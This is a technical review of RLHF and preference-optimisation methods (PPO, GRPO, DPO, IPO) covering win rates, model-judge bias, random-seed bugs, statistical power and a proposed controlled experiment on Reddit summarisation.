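Spangher and colleagues, at Google Research, carried out more than 3,500 training runs. Each started from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model already trained for its task, which was either summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) or holding a helpful and harmless conversation. In the runs described here, a reward model of the same size supplied the training signal. For each method and task, they tried three values each of the learning rate, the KL penalty weight α, and one setting specific to the method. Every method therefore had the same number of trials per task, 27 combinations, which is rare in this literature.

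The researchers chose each method's best run by its reward and its word overlap with reference texts. They then compared its responses with the SFT model's on 200 prompts. Two reward models, with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, served as judges:

| Method | Summaries, 2B judge | Dialogue, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Dialogue, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 66% | 48% | 69% | 51% |
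| DPO | 62% | 67% | 69% | 69% |
| PPO | 54% | 57% | 58% | 59% |
| GRPO | 65% | 63% | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 66% | 64% | 69% | 69% |

Spangher and colleagues list IPO among the methods that consistently performed best, but the table supports that only for summaries. On dialogue, IPO was not clearly better than the SFT model by either judge's ratings. *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, a workshop paper on sixteen methods, appears to be an earlier version of the same benchmark, so it should not count as separate evidence.

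With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.4 percentage points for each win rate and about 4.8 for the difference between two win rates. IPO's 4-point lead over DPO on summaries is less than one standard error, and it disappears under the 7B judge. IPO's 19-point deficit on dialogue is nearly four standard errors, too large for the choice of prompts to explain. PPO trails DPO by 8 to 11 points, or roughly two standard errors.

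The researchers used a power calculation to choose 200 prompts. With that many, they had an 80% chance of detecting a measured win rate of about 60% against the SFT model. A difference between two trained methods would have to be about 14 points for them to have the same chance of detecting it.

### What a judge that is 70% accurate does to a win rate

Spangher and colleagues estimate that their judge is right 70% of the time. If its errors are random, whichever method wrote the response, they have the same effect as flipping 30% of preference labels. For a method that truly wins a share w of comparisons,

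measured win rate = 0.3 + 0.4w

| True win rate | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured win rate | 50% | 54% | 60% | 66% | 70% |

Random judging errors shrink every difference in win rate to 40% of its true size. PPO's observed 58% on summaries would correspond to a true win rate of 70%, and DPO's 69% to 97.5%, so the 11-point gap between them would really be 27.5 points. Detecting a given true difference near 50% would also take about six times as many prompts as with a perfect judge.

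But the expected win rate can't exceed 70% under this assumption, and GRPO scored 75%. Even if GRPO beat the SFT model on every prompt, a score that high would occur by luck in only about 7% of tests with 200 prompts. If it beat the SFT model on 90% of prompts, the chance would be less than 1%. Four other methods scored 68% or 69% on summaries, which would require true win rates of 95% or more. It is hard to believe that five methods almost never lost to the SFT model, so the errors are probably not purely random.

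There are two likely explanations. The judge may be more accurate on these comparisons than on the ones used to estimate its accuracy, especially if people often disagreed about the latter. Or its errors may favour trained policies, since the 7B judge comes from the same model family as the training reward model and may score the same traits highly, such as a certain length or tone.

The second explanation would be more damaging, because errors that favour one method can create a difference where none exists. For example, two policies might each truly win half their comparisons with the SFT model. The judge is right about 70% of the first policy's wins and 70% of its losses. The second policy writes in a style that biases the judge in its favour, so the judge is right about 90% of its wins but only 50% of its losses. The judge's overall accuracy is 70% in both cases, yet the first policy's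 measured win rate is 50% and the second's is 70%. Using more prompts would make the estimate of this false 20-point lead more precise but would not remove it.

### The settings behind the ranking

Each method got the same number of trials, but the searches were not equally useful. The PPO-specific setting in the sweep was the sampling temperature, which was 1, 1.5 or 2. PPO's best run on summaries used a temperature of 2, which flattens the next-token probabilities, so PPO learned from text the policy would rarely write under normal sampling. The sweep did not vary batch size or advantage normalisation, which made a large difference to PPO in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments.

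Other results suggest that PPO can do much better on this task. In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with ordinary KL-regularised PPO beat its SFT model on 84.8% of TL;DR prompts. The setup and judge differed, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 54% or 58%, but the gap is so wide that weak tuning probably explains part of it.

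The DPO and IPO settings are hard to interpret because both grids include β = 0. Setting β = 0 makes the standard DPO loss constant, so the policy would never move from the SFT model and would win about half the time. Yet Spangher and colleagues' best DPO run on summaries used β = 0 and won 62% of the time. Their β must therefore be something other than the β in the formula, perhaps an additional penalty, so it is unclear how strongly these runs were regularised.

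The search also differed from its description. The stated learning rates are 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, but several of the best runs used 5 × 10⁻⁷. The described grid accounts for only about 1,400 of the 3,500 runs. On every task, DPO's best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so an even lower rate might have worked better.

Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online but do not state whether they also ran IPO online. If IPO ran offline, the two methods differed in their data as well as their loss.

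IPO's failure on dialogue looks more like unsuccessful training than over-optimisation. The 2B judge appears to be the reward model used in training, so a policy that exploited it should have scored well with it, but IPO scored 48%. The selected run had β = 0 and a learning rate ten times that of IPO's best run on summaries. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the failure could also be due to one bad run.

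IPO's deficit did not recur in a later study on the same dialogue dataset. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used GPT-4 to compare offline DPO and IPO, both trained on human labels, with the SFT model. In one set of dialogue runs, the win rate against the SFT model was 43.9% for DPO and 43.7% for IPO. In another, it was 75.9% for DPO and 86.7% for IPO. These results suggest that IPO is not generally weak at dialogue.

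### A newer comparison on Qwen2-7B

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, the study of DAR described earlier, includes a stronger three-way comparison among its baselines. He, Qu and their co-authors trained every method from Qwen2-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, after SFT on the task. A much larger Qwen2 model labelled or scored responses during training. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the results on 1,000 test prompts, and the researchers averaged the win rates over three seeds:

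| Method | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% | 75.5% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| Online IPO | 76.3% | 88.2% | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| RLOO | 77.6% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 85.2% |

RLOO is a version of REINFORCE that compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt. DPO and IPO differ by half a point on average, and each leads on at least one task. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm matters more. PPO trails online DPO by 4.8 points, while GRPO leads it by 1.5, so whether RLHF beats DPO depends on which algorithm is used for RLHF. Spangher and colleagues also found that GRPO beat PPO, by 6 to 17 points across their four columns.

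He and colleagues found PPO sensitive to its settings and uncompetitive, and they gave the methods quite different treatment:

- Online DPO and IPO made five passes over the prompts. The reinforcement learning methods made one pass on summaries and two on the other tasks, at twice the learning rate.
- The researchers searched five KL penalties for PPO and six for GRPO. For DPO and IPO they took β = 0.1 and τ = 1 from earlier work.
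- The win rates are for each method's best checkpoint, apparently chosen on the same test results.

The training signal differed too. PPO and GRPO received a score from 1 to 10 for each response directly from the large Qwen2 model, with no reward model fitted to preference pairs. DPO and IPO received that model's choice between two responses. When the researchers checked both against human preferences, the scores agreed with people more often than the choices did: 75.0% against 71.4% on summaries, 73.3% against 71.2% on helpfulness and 73.9% against 67.2% on harmlessness. GRPO's small advantage over DPO could therefore come from better labels. The labels are a less likely explanation for PPO's results, because PPO received the same scores as GRPO and still did worse.

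### IPO, PPO and GRPO for reducing social bias

Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared three methods of making a model less biased in *BiasGRPO*. The method their tables label "DPO" is IPO, which they chose because earlier work had found it the best DPO variant for this purpose. Any win for GRPO over "DPO" in the paper is therefore a win over IPO.

The researchers trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model with no previous preference training, and repeated the experiment on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The data were 20,999 prompts, mostly openings of online comments and questions about social groups. IPO learned from a favourable and an unfavourable completion for each prompt, and language models wrote most of these completions. PPO and GRPO used only the prompts and a small reward model that scores bias. All three methods started with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and made three passes over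 the data.

| Starting model and measure | Before training | IPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, toxicity on BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Phi-2, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| Phi-2, accuracy on BBQ | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama, toxicity on BOLD | 0.0169 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0.0125 |
| Llama, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0368 | 0.0352 | 0.0379 | 0.0276 |
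| Llama, accuracy on BBQ | 48.7% | 48.3% | 48.7% | 47.2% |

The BBQ questions give too little information to choose between two people, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. On Phi-2, GRPO did better than both other methods on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. On Llama, it had the lowest toxicity but lost the most accuracy on BBQ. IPO produced less toxic text than PPO on Phi-2, while PPO was more accurate on BBQ, but Reddy and colleagues did not test whether the differences between these two methods were statistically significant.

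On Llama, IPO and PPO barely changed the model. The learning rate of 10⁻⁶ may have been too low for them, and the paper describes no search for better values. GRPO also had more feedback than PPO because it sampled and scored four responses per prompt, while PPO used one. With two responses per prompt, GRPO's toxicity on BOLD was 0.0243, slightly worse than IPO's. Reddy and colleagues attribute the improvement with larger groups to a more reliable comparison within each group, but larger groups also provide more scored responses. A fair test would give PPO the same number of scored responses as GRPO.

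The evaluation used measures separate from the training reward, which is a strength. However, the reward model's training sentences came partly from BBQ, the benchmark on which PPO beat IPO, so some benchmark data may have leaked into training. This may not matter much, because GRPO's BBQ accuracy was almost the same (31.0%) with a different reward model, trained on human annotations.

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six methods, including PPO and DPO but not IPO, on three small models. Whether PPO or DPO scored higher depended on the starting model, and the differences were small. PPO's average score was 0.24 higher than DPO's on SmolLM-3B, 0.22 lower on Llama-3.2-3B and 0.02 lower on Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

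### Using a model judge

A model judge is useful as a second measure alongside a known true reward, or as the main measure when nobody can write a scoring rule for the task.

The judge should compare each pair of responses in both orders. If it picks the first of two equally good responses 60% of the time, a method whose responses always come first will have a 60% win rate against an equally good method, instead of 50%. Averaging the two orders removes this bias. Repeated judgements can also differ for other reasons. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reports two independent judgements for each pair of models, and the two models' win rates do not add up to 100%.

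Having the judge score each response separately avoids the order problem and is sometimes far more accurate. In He and colleagues' check on harmlessness, GPT-4 agreed with people 79.1% of the time when it scored responses separately, but only 55.6% of the time when it chose between them, averaged over both orders. The wording and format of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge.

A study should report both raw and length-corrected win rates, and measure every model against the same opponent. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), an offline DPO model had a length-corrected win rate of 7.1% against GPT-4o and 23.3% against an older GPT-4. The correction raised the first figure from 5.9% and lowered the second from 24.6%.

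Even with a fixed opponent, two win rates against the SFT model don't show which of two methods is better. Suppose method A is slightly better than the SFT model on 66% of prompts, and method B is far better on 62%. A has the higher win rate, but B would beat A on at least 62% of prompts. Methods with similar results need to be compared directly, as in Calandriello and colleagues' study of online losses. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) warns about this and also reports the number of ties. One of its DPO models had 138 wins, 155 losses and 507 ties, so the model's 47.1% win rate, which excludes ties, covers just over a third of the comparisons.

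The judge should be independent of the training reward. A larger model from the same family, trained on the same preferences, is a weak check because it may share the smaller model's mistakes. Using two unrelated models is better, though both can still favor long answers. For example, He and colleagues used a Qwen2 model for training and GPT-4 Turbo for grading.

People should check a random subset of the judge's decisions. Janiak, Moska and Motyka (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, used human studies to validate their judge before comparing methods that included PPO and DPO. They found that DPO was among the best for factual accuracy and PPO best balanced brevity with proactivity, differences that a single win rate would not have shown. Both methods were strong on safety.

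The check should estimate the judge's errors separately for each method, and separately for real wins and real losses. If the judge counts a share h of a method's real wins as wins, and a share f of its real losses as wins, then

true win rate = (measured win rate − f) / (h − f)

For the policy whose style the judge favoured, h is 0.9 and f is 0.5, so the measured 70% becomes (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5), or 50%. If h and f were estimated from 100 human-checked wins and 100 human-checked losses, their standard errors would be about 3 and 5 points, and the corrected win rate would be uncertain by roughly 10 points. In a controlled test, the experimenter can grade every pair with the true reward instead of using human checkers, and so measure h and f much more precisely and see whether the judge favours one method.

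## Repeated runs and model size: how large a difference must be to count

Even with perfect grading, a single run of each method can't show which one is better. Retraining with a new random seed changes the order of the examples, among other things, so the same method produces a slightly different model and score. A difference between two methods means little unless it is clearly larger than the differences between runs of the same method.

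Scores can differ widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same benchmark. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe that they had been trying to explain.

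Researchers who train simulated robots ran into this problem earlier. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running task and found a statistically significant difference. The p-value was 0.031, meaning that two equally good methods would differ at least this much about 3% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference between two groups of five runs, all with identical settings.

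### DPO and IPO from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Li varied both the seed and the model size, in about 240 training runs on one codebase. The models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct at four sizes, and the task was GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers to its 7,473 training problems, while SFT used the dataset's solutions. The table gives accuracy on the 1,319 test problems:

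| Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | IPO | SimPO | IPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.56% | 33.97% | 33.97% | 34.50% | 26.08% | 0.53 |
| 1.5B | 31.16% | 54.36% | 49.08% | 52.24% | 38.67% | 3.16 |
| 3B | 10.69% | 18.35% | 14.44% | not run | 6.90% | – |
| 7B | 75.82% | 76.42% | 83.85% | 81.35% | 85.82% | −2.50 |

Neither DPO nor IPO is consistently better. At 0.5B, the difference between them is seven problems. The 7B models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts small added matrices instead of all the weights, and the paper gives only one value for IPO at that size.

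The methods hardly differed on other tests. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, five methods (not including IPO) scored between 26.50% and 27.04% at 1.5B. Each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so this spread could easily be due to chance. Across three general benchmarks, DPO averaged 59.24% and IPO 59.26% at 1.5B. At 7B, DPO averaged 68.72% and IPO 69.09%.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. However, every trained model stayed close to its starting score on the general benchmarks (59.30% at 1.5B and 68.93% at 7B), so the methods' scores there could not differ much.

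### Repeated runs that turned out to be identical

In the original runs, changing the seed usually did not change the score. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. This happened because the sampler that orders the training examples has a default seed of 0, as PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* shows, and Li's program did not set a different one. Each repeat therefore started from the same weights, used the same examples in the same order and produced the same model.

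After fixing the bug, Li retrained the 1.5B models:

| Method | Original score | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.18% | 49.58% | 49.43% | 48.22% | 49.08% |
| IPO | 52.39% | 52.54% | 52.16% | 52.01% | 52.24% |

DPO's original score was higher than all three new ones. The fixed order apparently happened to favor DPO, making IPO's lead look like 1.2 points instead of 3.2. At 3B, two DPO runs with different seeds scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li did not rerun the 0.5B and 7B models, so each of those scores effectively comes from a single run, regardless of how many seeds the paper lists.

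An experimenter can check for this bug in a few minutes:

- Compare the final losses and scores across seeds. If they agree to the last digit, the seed probably isn't reaching part of the program.
- Record which examples appear in the first few batches. They should differ between seeds.
- Run one seed twice. As Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out, a fixed seed may not control every source of randomness on a GPU, so small differences here are normal.

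Runs with neighbouring seeds share some of their data orders, because the PyTorch sampler shuffles each pass using the seed plus the pass number, counting from zero. The second pass under seed 0 therefore uses the same order as the first pass under seed 1, and over three passes the two runs share two of their three orders. Seeds that are far apart, such as 42, 123 and 456, avoid this overlap.

### Does no variant beat DPO?

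Li found that none of 19 alternative losses did significantly better than DPO. He trained 1.5B-parameter models with DPO and each alternative, using five seeds per loss, for 100 runs in all. DPO averaged 49.76% with a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs, and IPO averaged 52.36% with a standard deviation of 0.75. IPO's 2.6-point lead has a p-value of 0.06.

If all 19 alternatives were equal to DPO and the tests were independent, at least one would still appear different at the usual 5% threshold about 62% of the time. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons (0.05/19, or 0.0026). Only SimPO's difference from DPO met the stricter threshold, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. ORPO had the largest lead over DPO, 4.1 points, but its p-value of 0.013 was too high.

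The correction makes false alarms rarer and real differences harder to detect. Li states that five seeds give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, for differences of 0.8 standard deviations or more. This is much too optimistic. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured power by simulating thousands of experiments with the uncorrected 5% threshold:

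| True difference, in standard deviations | 5 runs per method | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 19% | 34% |
| 1 | 27% | 55% | 86% |
| 2 | 77% | 99% | – |

With five runs per method, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations (the test's power) is only about 20%. For 80% power, the difference must be about 2 standard deviations, or about 3.4 points given the spread of the DPO and IPO runs. With the corrected threshold, it must be about 3.4 standard deviations, or about 5.8 points. If IPO's true lead were 2.6 points, the sweep would have detected it about half the time without the correction and about one time in eight with it.

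The three-seed reruns are stronger evidence for IPO. In these runs, IPO leads DPO by 3.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 4.8 and a p-value of about 0.01. That would count as significant if this were the only planned comparison, but not after correcting for 19 comparisons. The calculation uses standard deviations of 0.75 for DPO and 0.27 for IPO. The paper reports 0.61 and 0.22 because it divides by the number of runs instead of the number minus one, which understates the spread in small samples.

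The sweep's spread in accuracy is another reason to prefer the reruns. For 12 of the 20 loss functions, all five seeds ended with exactly the same training loss, as the seed bug would produce. Identical training had given identical scores in the main experiments, but in the sweep accuracy varied across seeds for all 20 loss functions, with a smallest standard deviation of 0.60 points. Li does not explain why, so the sweep's p-values may not measure seed noise.

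IPO was probably better than DPO at 1.5B with these settings. But both used β = 0.1, which regularises IPO more strongly than DPO, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found almost no difference between the two after tuning. IPO's lead may therefore be due more to the settings than to the loss.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

In Li's sweep, the variant closest to DPO, a hinge loss, averaged 0.1 points more than DPO (p = 0.94), with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 points worse to 3.5 points better. Li advises developers to use ordinary DPO because no alternative improves on it, but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there isn't one.

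Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, recommend an equivalence test to support a claim that two methods are practically equal. The experimenter first decides which differences are too small to matter, for example anything under one point. The test must then reject two possibilities, that the first method is at least one point better and that it is at least one point worse. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and 1.

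Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that an experiment can also fail both tests, leaving the question undetermined. With a limit of one point, Li's results give:

| Compared with DPO | Difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, five runs | 0.1 | −2.7 to 2.9 | −3.3 to 3.5 | undetermined |
| IPO, five runs in the sweep | 2.6 | 0.4 to 4.8 | −0.2 to 5.4 | undetermined |
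| IPO, three reruns | 3.2 | 2.0 to 4.3 | 1.5 to 4.8 | different |

Showing that two methods are equivalent takes many runs. Even if the true difference is zero, 80% power requires 28 runs per method when the equivalence limit is 0.8 standard deviations and 70 when it is 0.5, according to Lakens's table. DPO's standard deviation in the sweep was 2.27 points, so a limit of one point would require almost 90 runs per method.

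The smallest difference that counts should depend on the decision the result will inform. DPO and IPO cost about the same to run, so a developer might care about a one-point difference between them. RLHF with PPO costs far more than DPO, and a one-point gain might not justify the extra cost. A larger threshold would make sense for that comparison, as long as the experimenter sets it before seeing the results.

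### Rankings that change with size

At 1.5B parameters, the offline methods from best to worst were SFT, IPO, KTO, DPO and SimPO (KTO is a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad). At 7B the order almost completely reversed, to SimPO, DPO, IPO, KTO and SFT. Li attributes the reversal to model size and warns that results at 3B or below don't predict results at 7B.

Part of the reversal comes from the way the test counts answers. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the expected format, while flexible scoring looks for the number elsewhere in the response. The 7B results depend on which one is used:

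| Method at 7B | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.82% | 80.97% |
| DPO | 83.85% | 84.99% |
| IPO | 81.35% | 83.09% |
| KTO | 80.21% | 82.49% |
| SFT | 76.42% | 80.29% |

With flexible scoring, SimPO falls from first to fourth. SFT stays last, and DPO's lead over IPO shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.9.

Formatting matters even more at 3B, where the starting model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. In the original runs, DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the flexible score to 42.9%, so whether training helped depends on the scoring rule.

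It is also unclear whether DPO overtakes IPO as models grow. The 7B comparison used only one order of the training data. If the standard deviation between runs were one point for each method, a difference of 2.5 points would be only 1.8 standard errors. The 7B runs also used LoRA instead of full training. Li found little difference between the two at 3B, but used the strict scores, which mostly reflect formatting at that size. Li did not retune the learning rate or β for each model size.

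To show that model size changes a ranking, an experimenter has to test the change in the gap between the methods. Here IPO goes from 3.2 points ahead to 2.5 points behind, a change of 5.7 points. That figure combines four averages, each with its own noise, so detecting such a change takes twice as many seeds per method at each model size as detecting an equally large difference between two methods at one model size.

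### What the reinforcement learning runs tested

At 1.5B parameters, the reinforcement learning method SGRPO, a version of GRPO, scored best. It averaged 58.0% over three seeds, compared with 52.2% for IPO and 49.1% for DPO. At 0.5B, it scored 32.5%, slightly below both IPO and DPO.

These runs don't test RLHF, partly because of the missing KL penalty. According to the documentation for oxRL, the study's code, the GSM8K reward only checks whether the final number is right, and training against a learned reward model is a separate option, so SGRPO had no reward-model errors to exploit. SGRPO also sampled four new answers per problem and trained on whether each was correct, while DPO and IPO trained only on fixed pairs.

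The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made far more difference than the choice between DPO and IPO. Two other GRPO-type algorithms, GSPO and CISPO, scored 39.6% and 5.2% at 1.5B, although Li took those scores from an earlier checkpoint. The study had no reinforcement learning runs at 3B or 7B, so it can't show whether SGRPO would keep its lead at those sizes.

### Choosing the number of seeds and sizes

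1. Decide on the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Run a pilot to estimate each method's standard deviation between seeds. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, because smaller pilots tend to underestimate it. In one of their examples, a bad estimate from five runs leads to 7 seeds when the experiment needs 17. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about 10 pilot seeds.
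3. Calculate the number of seeds, and round up.
4. Complete all the planned runs. Adding seeds until a result becomes significant raises the false-alarm rate.
5. Report every run's score and a confidence interval for each difference.

For 80% power at the 5% level, the calculation in the third step is

seeds per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The first factor is 2 because both methods contribute noise. Suppose the pilot gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points for every method, and a difference of 2 points would matter. The formula gives 15.7 × (1.5/2)², or 8.8, so each method needs 9 seeds. Other questions need different numbers:

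| Question | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two methods differ? | 36 | 9 | 4 |
| Which of three methods differ, with Bonferroni correction? | 48 | 12 | 6 |
| Are two methods equal within this limit? | 39 | 10 | 5 |
| Does the gap between two methods change with model size? | 71 | 18 | 8 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, so it is safer to add one or two runs to its smaller results. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had a standard deviation of 4.4 points and wanted 90% power. They calculated that they needed about 11 seeds per configuration to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

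Repeated runs are more practical with small models. At the speeds in Li's study, 18 runs each of DPO and IPO would take about 14 GPU-hours at 1.5B and about 210 at 7B, not counting any tuning.

Methods also differ in how much their results vary between seeds. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the typical standard deviation of one score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across three models and five training sequences, and DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed. In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that both methods have the same spread. They also warn against bootstrap tests, which resample the observed runs, when there are fewer than 50 runs per method. Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals for 3 to 10 runs, but they pool the runs over many tasks, and their intervals were still too narrow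 with three runs.

Using the same seeds for every method can make the comparison more precise if a data order that helps one method also helps the others. In Li's reruns, DPO and IPO both did best with seed 42 and worst with seed 456. Three seeds are too few to establish this pattern, but a pilot could test it. If it holds, the experimenter can analyse the difference between methods within each seed and may need fewer runs.

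Each seed should vary every random part of the experiment. For DPO and IPO, these are the data order and the random draw of preference labels. Each RLHF seed also needs a newly trained reward model and fresh sampling. If all the RLHF runs share one reward model, the spread in their results leaves out the variation that comes from training it.

More seeds can't make up for too few test prompts, because every run answers the same prompts. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a ranking on 36 test examples that changed when the test grew to 500. If exactly one of two models is right on 20% of prompts, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.2 percentage points with 1,319 prompts and 0.45 with 10,000. A program does the grading in a controlled test, so adding prompts takes little effort.

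Three model sizes are a sensible minimum, since with only two, a single odd result can look like a steady trend. Every size should use the same scoring rule and the same form of training, either LoRA or full, and each method should be retuned at each size. If the budget doesn't allow enough seeds at the largest size, the experimenter can still run a few, but should treat a change in the ranking as unconfirmed unless the interval for the change in the gap between methods excludes zero.

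## A complete three-way test and what each result would show

The test proposed below combines the steps above, and no existing study has run it. A small version would cost about $12,000 in rented computing, and a fuller one about $84,000.

The task is to summarise Reddit posts. Summaries are short, which keeps sampling cheap, and much of the code already exists. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, released a full pipeline for SFT, reward modelling and PPO on this task, which they tested with four seeds at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built on that code. They added DPO and used an open 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. By its scores, the trained models beat the reference summaries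 this often:

| Starting model | DPO | RL on a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% |

RL leads by 19 points on the smallest model and trails by 17.5 on Pythia 2.8B. But only the first row averages several seeds (three). The last row also uses GRPO instead of PPO, with a reward model much smaller than the policy. The reversal could come from model size, chance or settings.

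The proposal keeps this set-up but changes four things. Ackermann and colleagues always labelled the higher-scoring summary as preferred, so no pair of summaries could get conflicting labels. They tried four values of β for DPO but left PPO's at a default that a later check showed was not the best. They graded summaries sampled at a temperature close to zero instead of 1. They did not test IPO.

Huang and colleagues describe two details that matter for every method. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, should be disabled because it makes log-probabilities irreproducible, which disturbs the KL penalty and the log-ratio gap. The token that ends a summary should differ from the one that pads short texts. Otherwise, training ignores the end token and the model may never learn to stop.

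### The arms

| Arm | Training signal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | starting point |
| Best-of-54 sampling | none; the learned reward model picks a response | shows what the reward model can do without further training |
| RL on the learned reward | learned reward model | RLHF |
| RL on the true reward | true reward | ceiling |
| Offline DPO and IPO | 100,000 fixed pairs | the original methods |
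| Online DPO and IPO | preferences from the same learned reward model | separate the effect of fresh data from that of the loss |

The RL algorithm is GRPO, with the KL penalty inside the reward so that it optimises the RLHF objective. Each online run samples four responses to each of 25,000 prompts. GRPO compares all four, while online DPO and IPO split them into two pairs, so all three methods get the same number of responses and scores. *DDO-RM* (2026) recommends comparing its own reward-model method with PPO under similar conditions, with the same reward model and prompts and a matched generation budget.

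For online DPO and IPO, the program converts the two reward scores into a preference probability and weights the loss for each ordering of the pair by that ordering's probability. Online DPO then has the same optimal policy as RL on the learned reward at the same β.

Best-of-n sampling needs no β, and its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.0 for n = 54. Reaching a KL of 6 would take about 1,100 samples per prompt, and a KL of 12 would take more than 400,000, so this arm is useful only close to the starting model.

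### One change at a time

The baseline gives every method good conditions, and each further condition changes one thing:

| Factor | Baseline | Changed to |
|---|---|---|
| Label agreement | the better response gets 75% of labels on average | 60%, or 100% |
| Fit to the Bradley-Terry model | agreement rises with the difference in true reward | 75% for every pair, however small the difference |
| Reward model capacity | all weights train | only the last block and the scoring layer train |
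| Policy capacity | all weights train | the first half of the blocks stays frozen |
| Coverage | pairs drawn from ten SFT responses per prompt | the same number of pairs, without the two best responses |

Each pair of responses gets 20 labels, because a single label always looks unanimous. The losses weight each of the two orderings by the share of labels that favor it.

The number of pairs stays at 100,000, so the results apply to that amount of data. Ackermann and colleagues found that offline DPO did better when labelled data were scarce and online methods did better with more, though each run used one seed. If reward learning needed less data, we would expect the opposite. Repeating the baseline with 10,000 pairs would be a worthwhile extension.

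### Decisions to fix in advance

**The main outcome** is the true reward on 2,000 held-out prompts at a KL divergence of 6, with divergences of 3 and 12 as secondary points. A pilot should confirm that the methods reach these divergences. It should use the full 100,000 pairs because the divergence at which true reward peaks depends on the number of comparisons the reward was learned from, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes.

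Checkpoints rarely land exactly on a chosen distance, so Ackermann and colleagues interpolated each run's reward between checkpoints before averaging over seeds. Some runs may never reach a KL of 12. The group should report how many do, because dropping the others without comment could make an unstable method look better than it is. Under a similar rule, *FSPO* (2026) keeps seeds that miss a target in the results, along with the compute they used.

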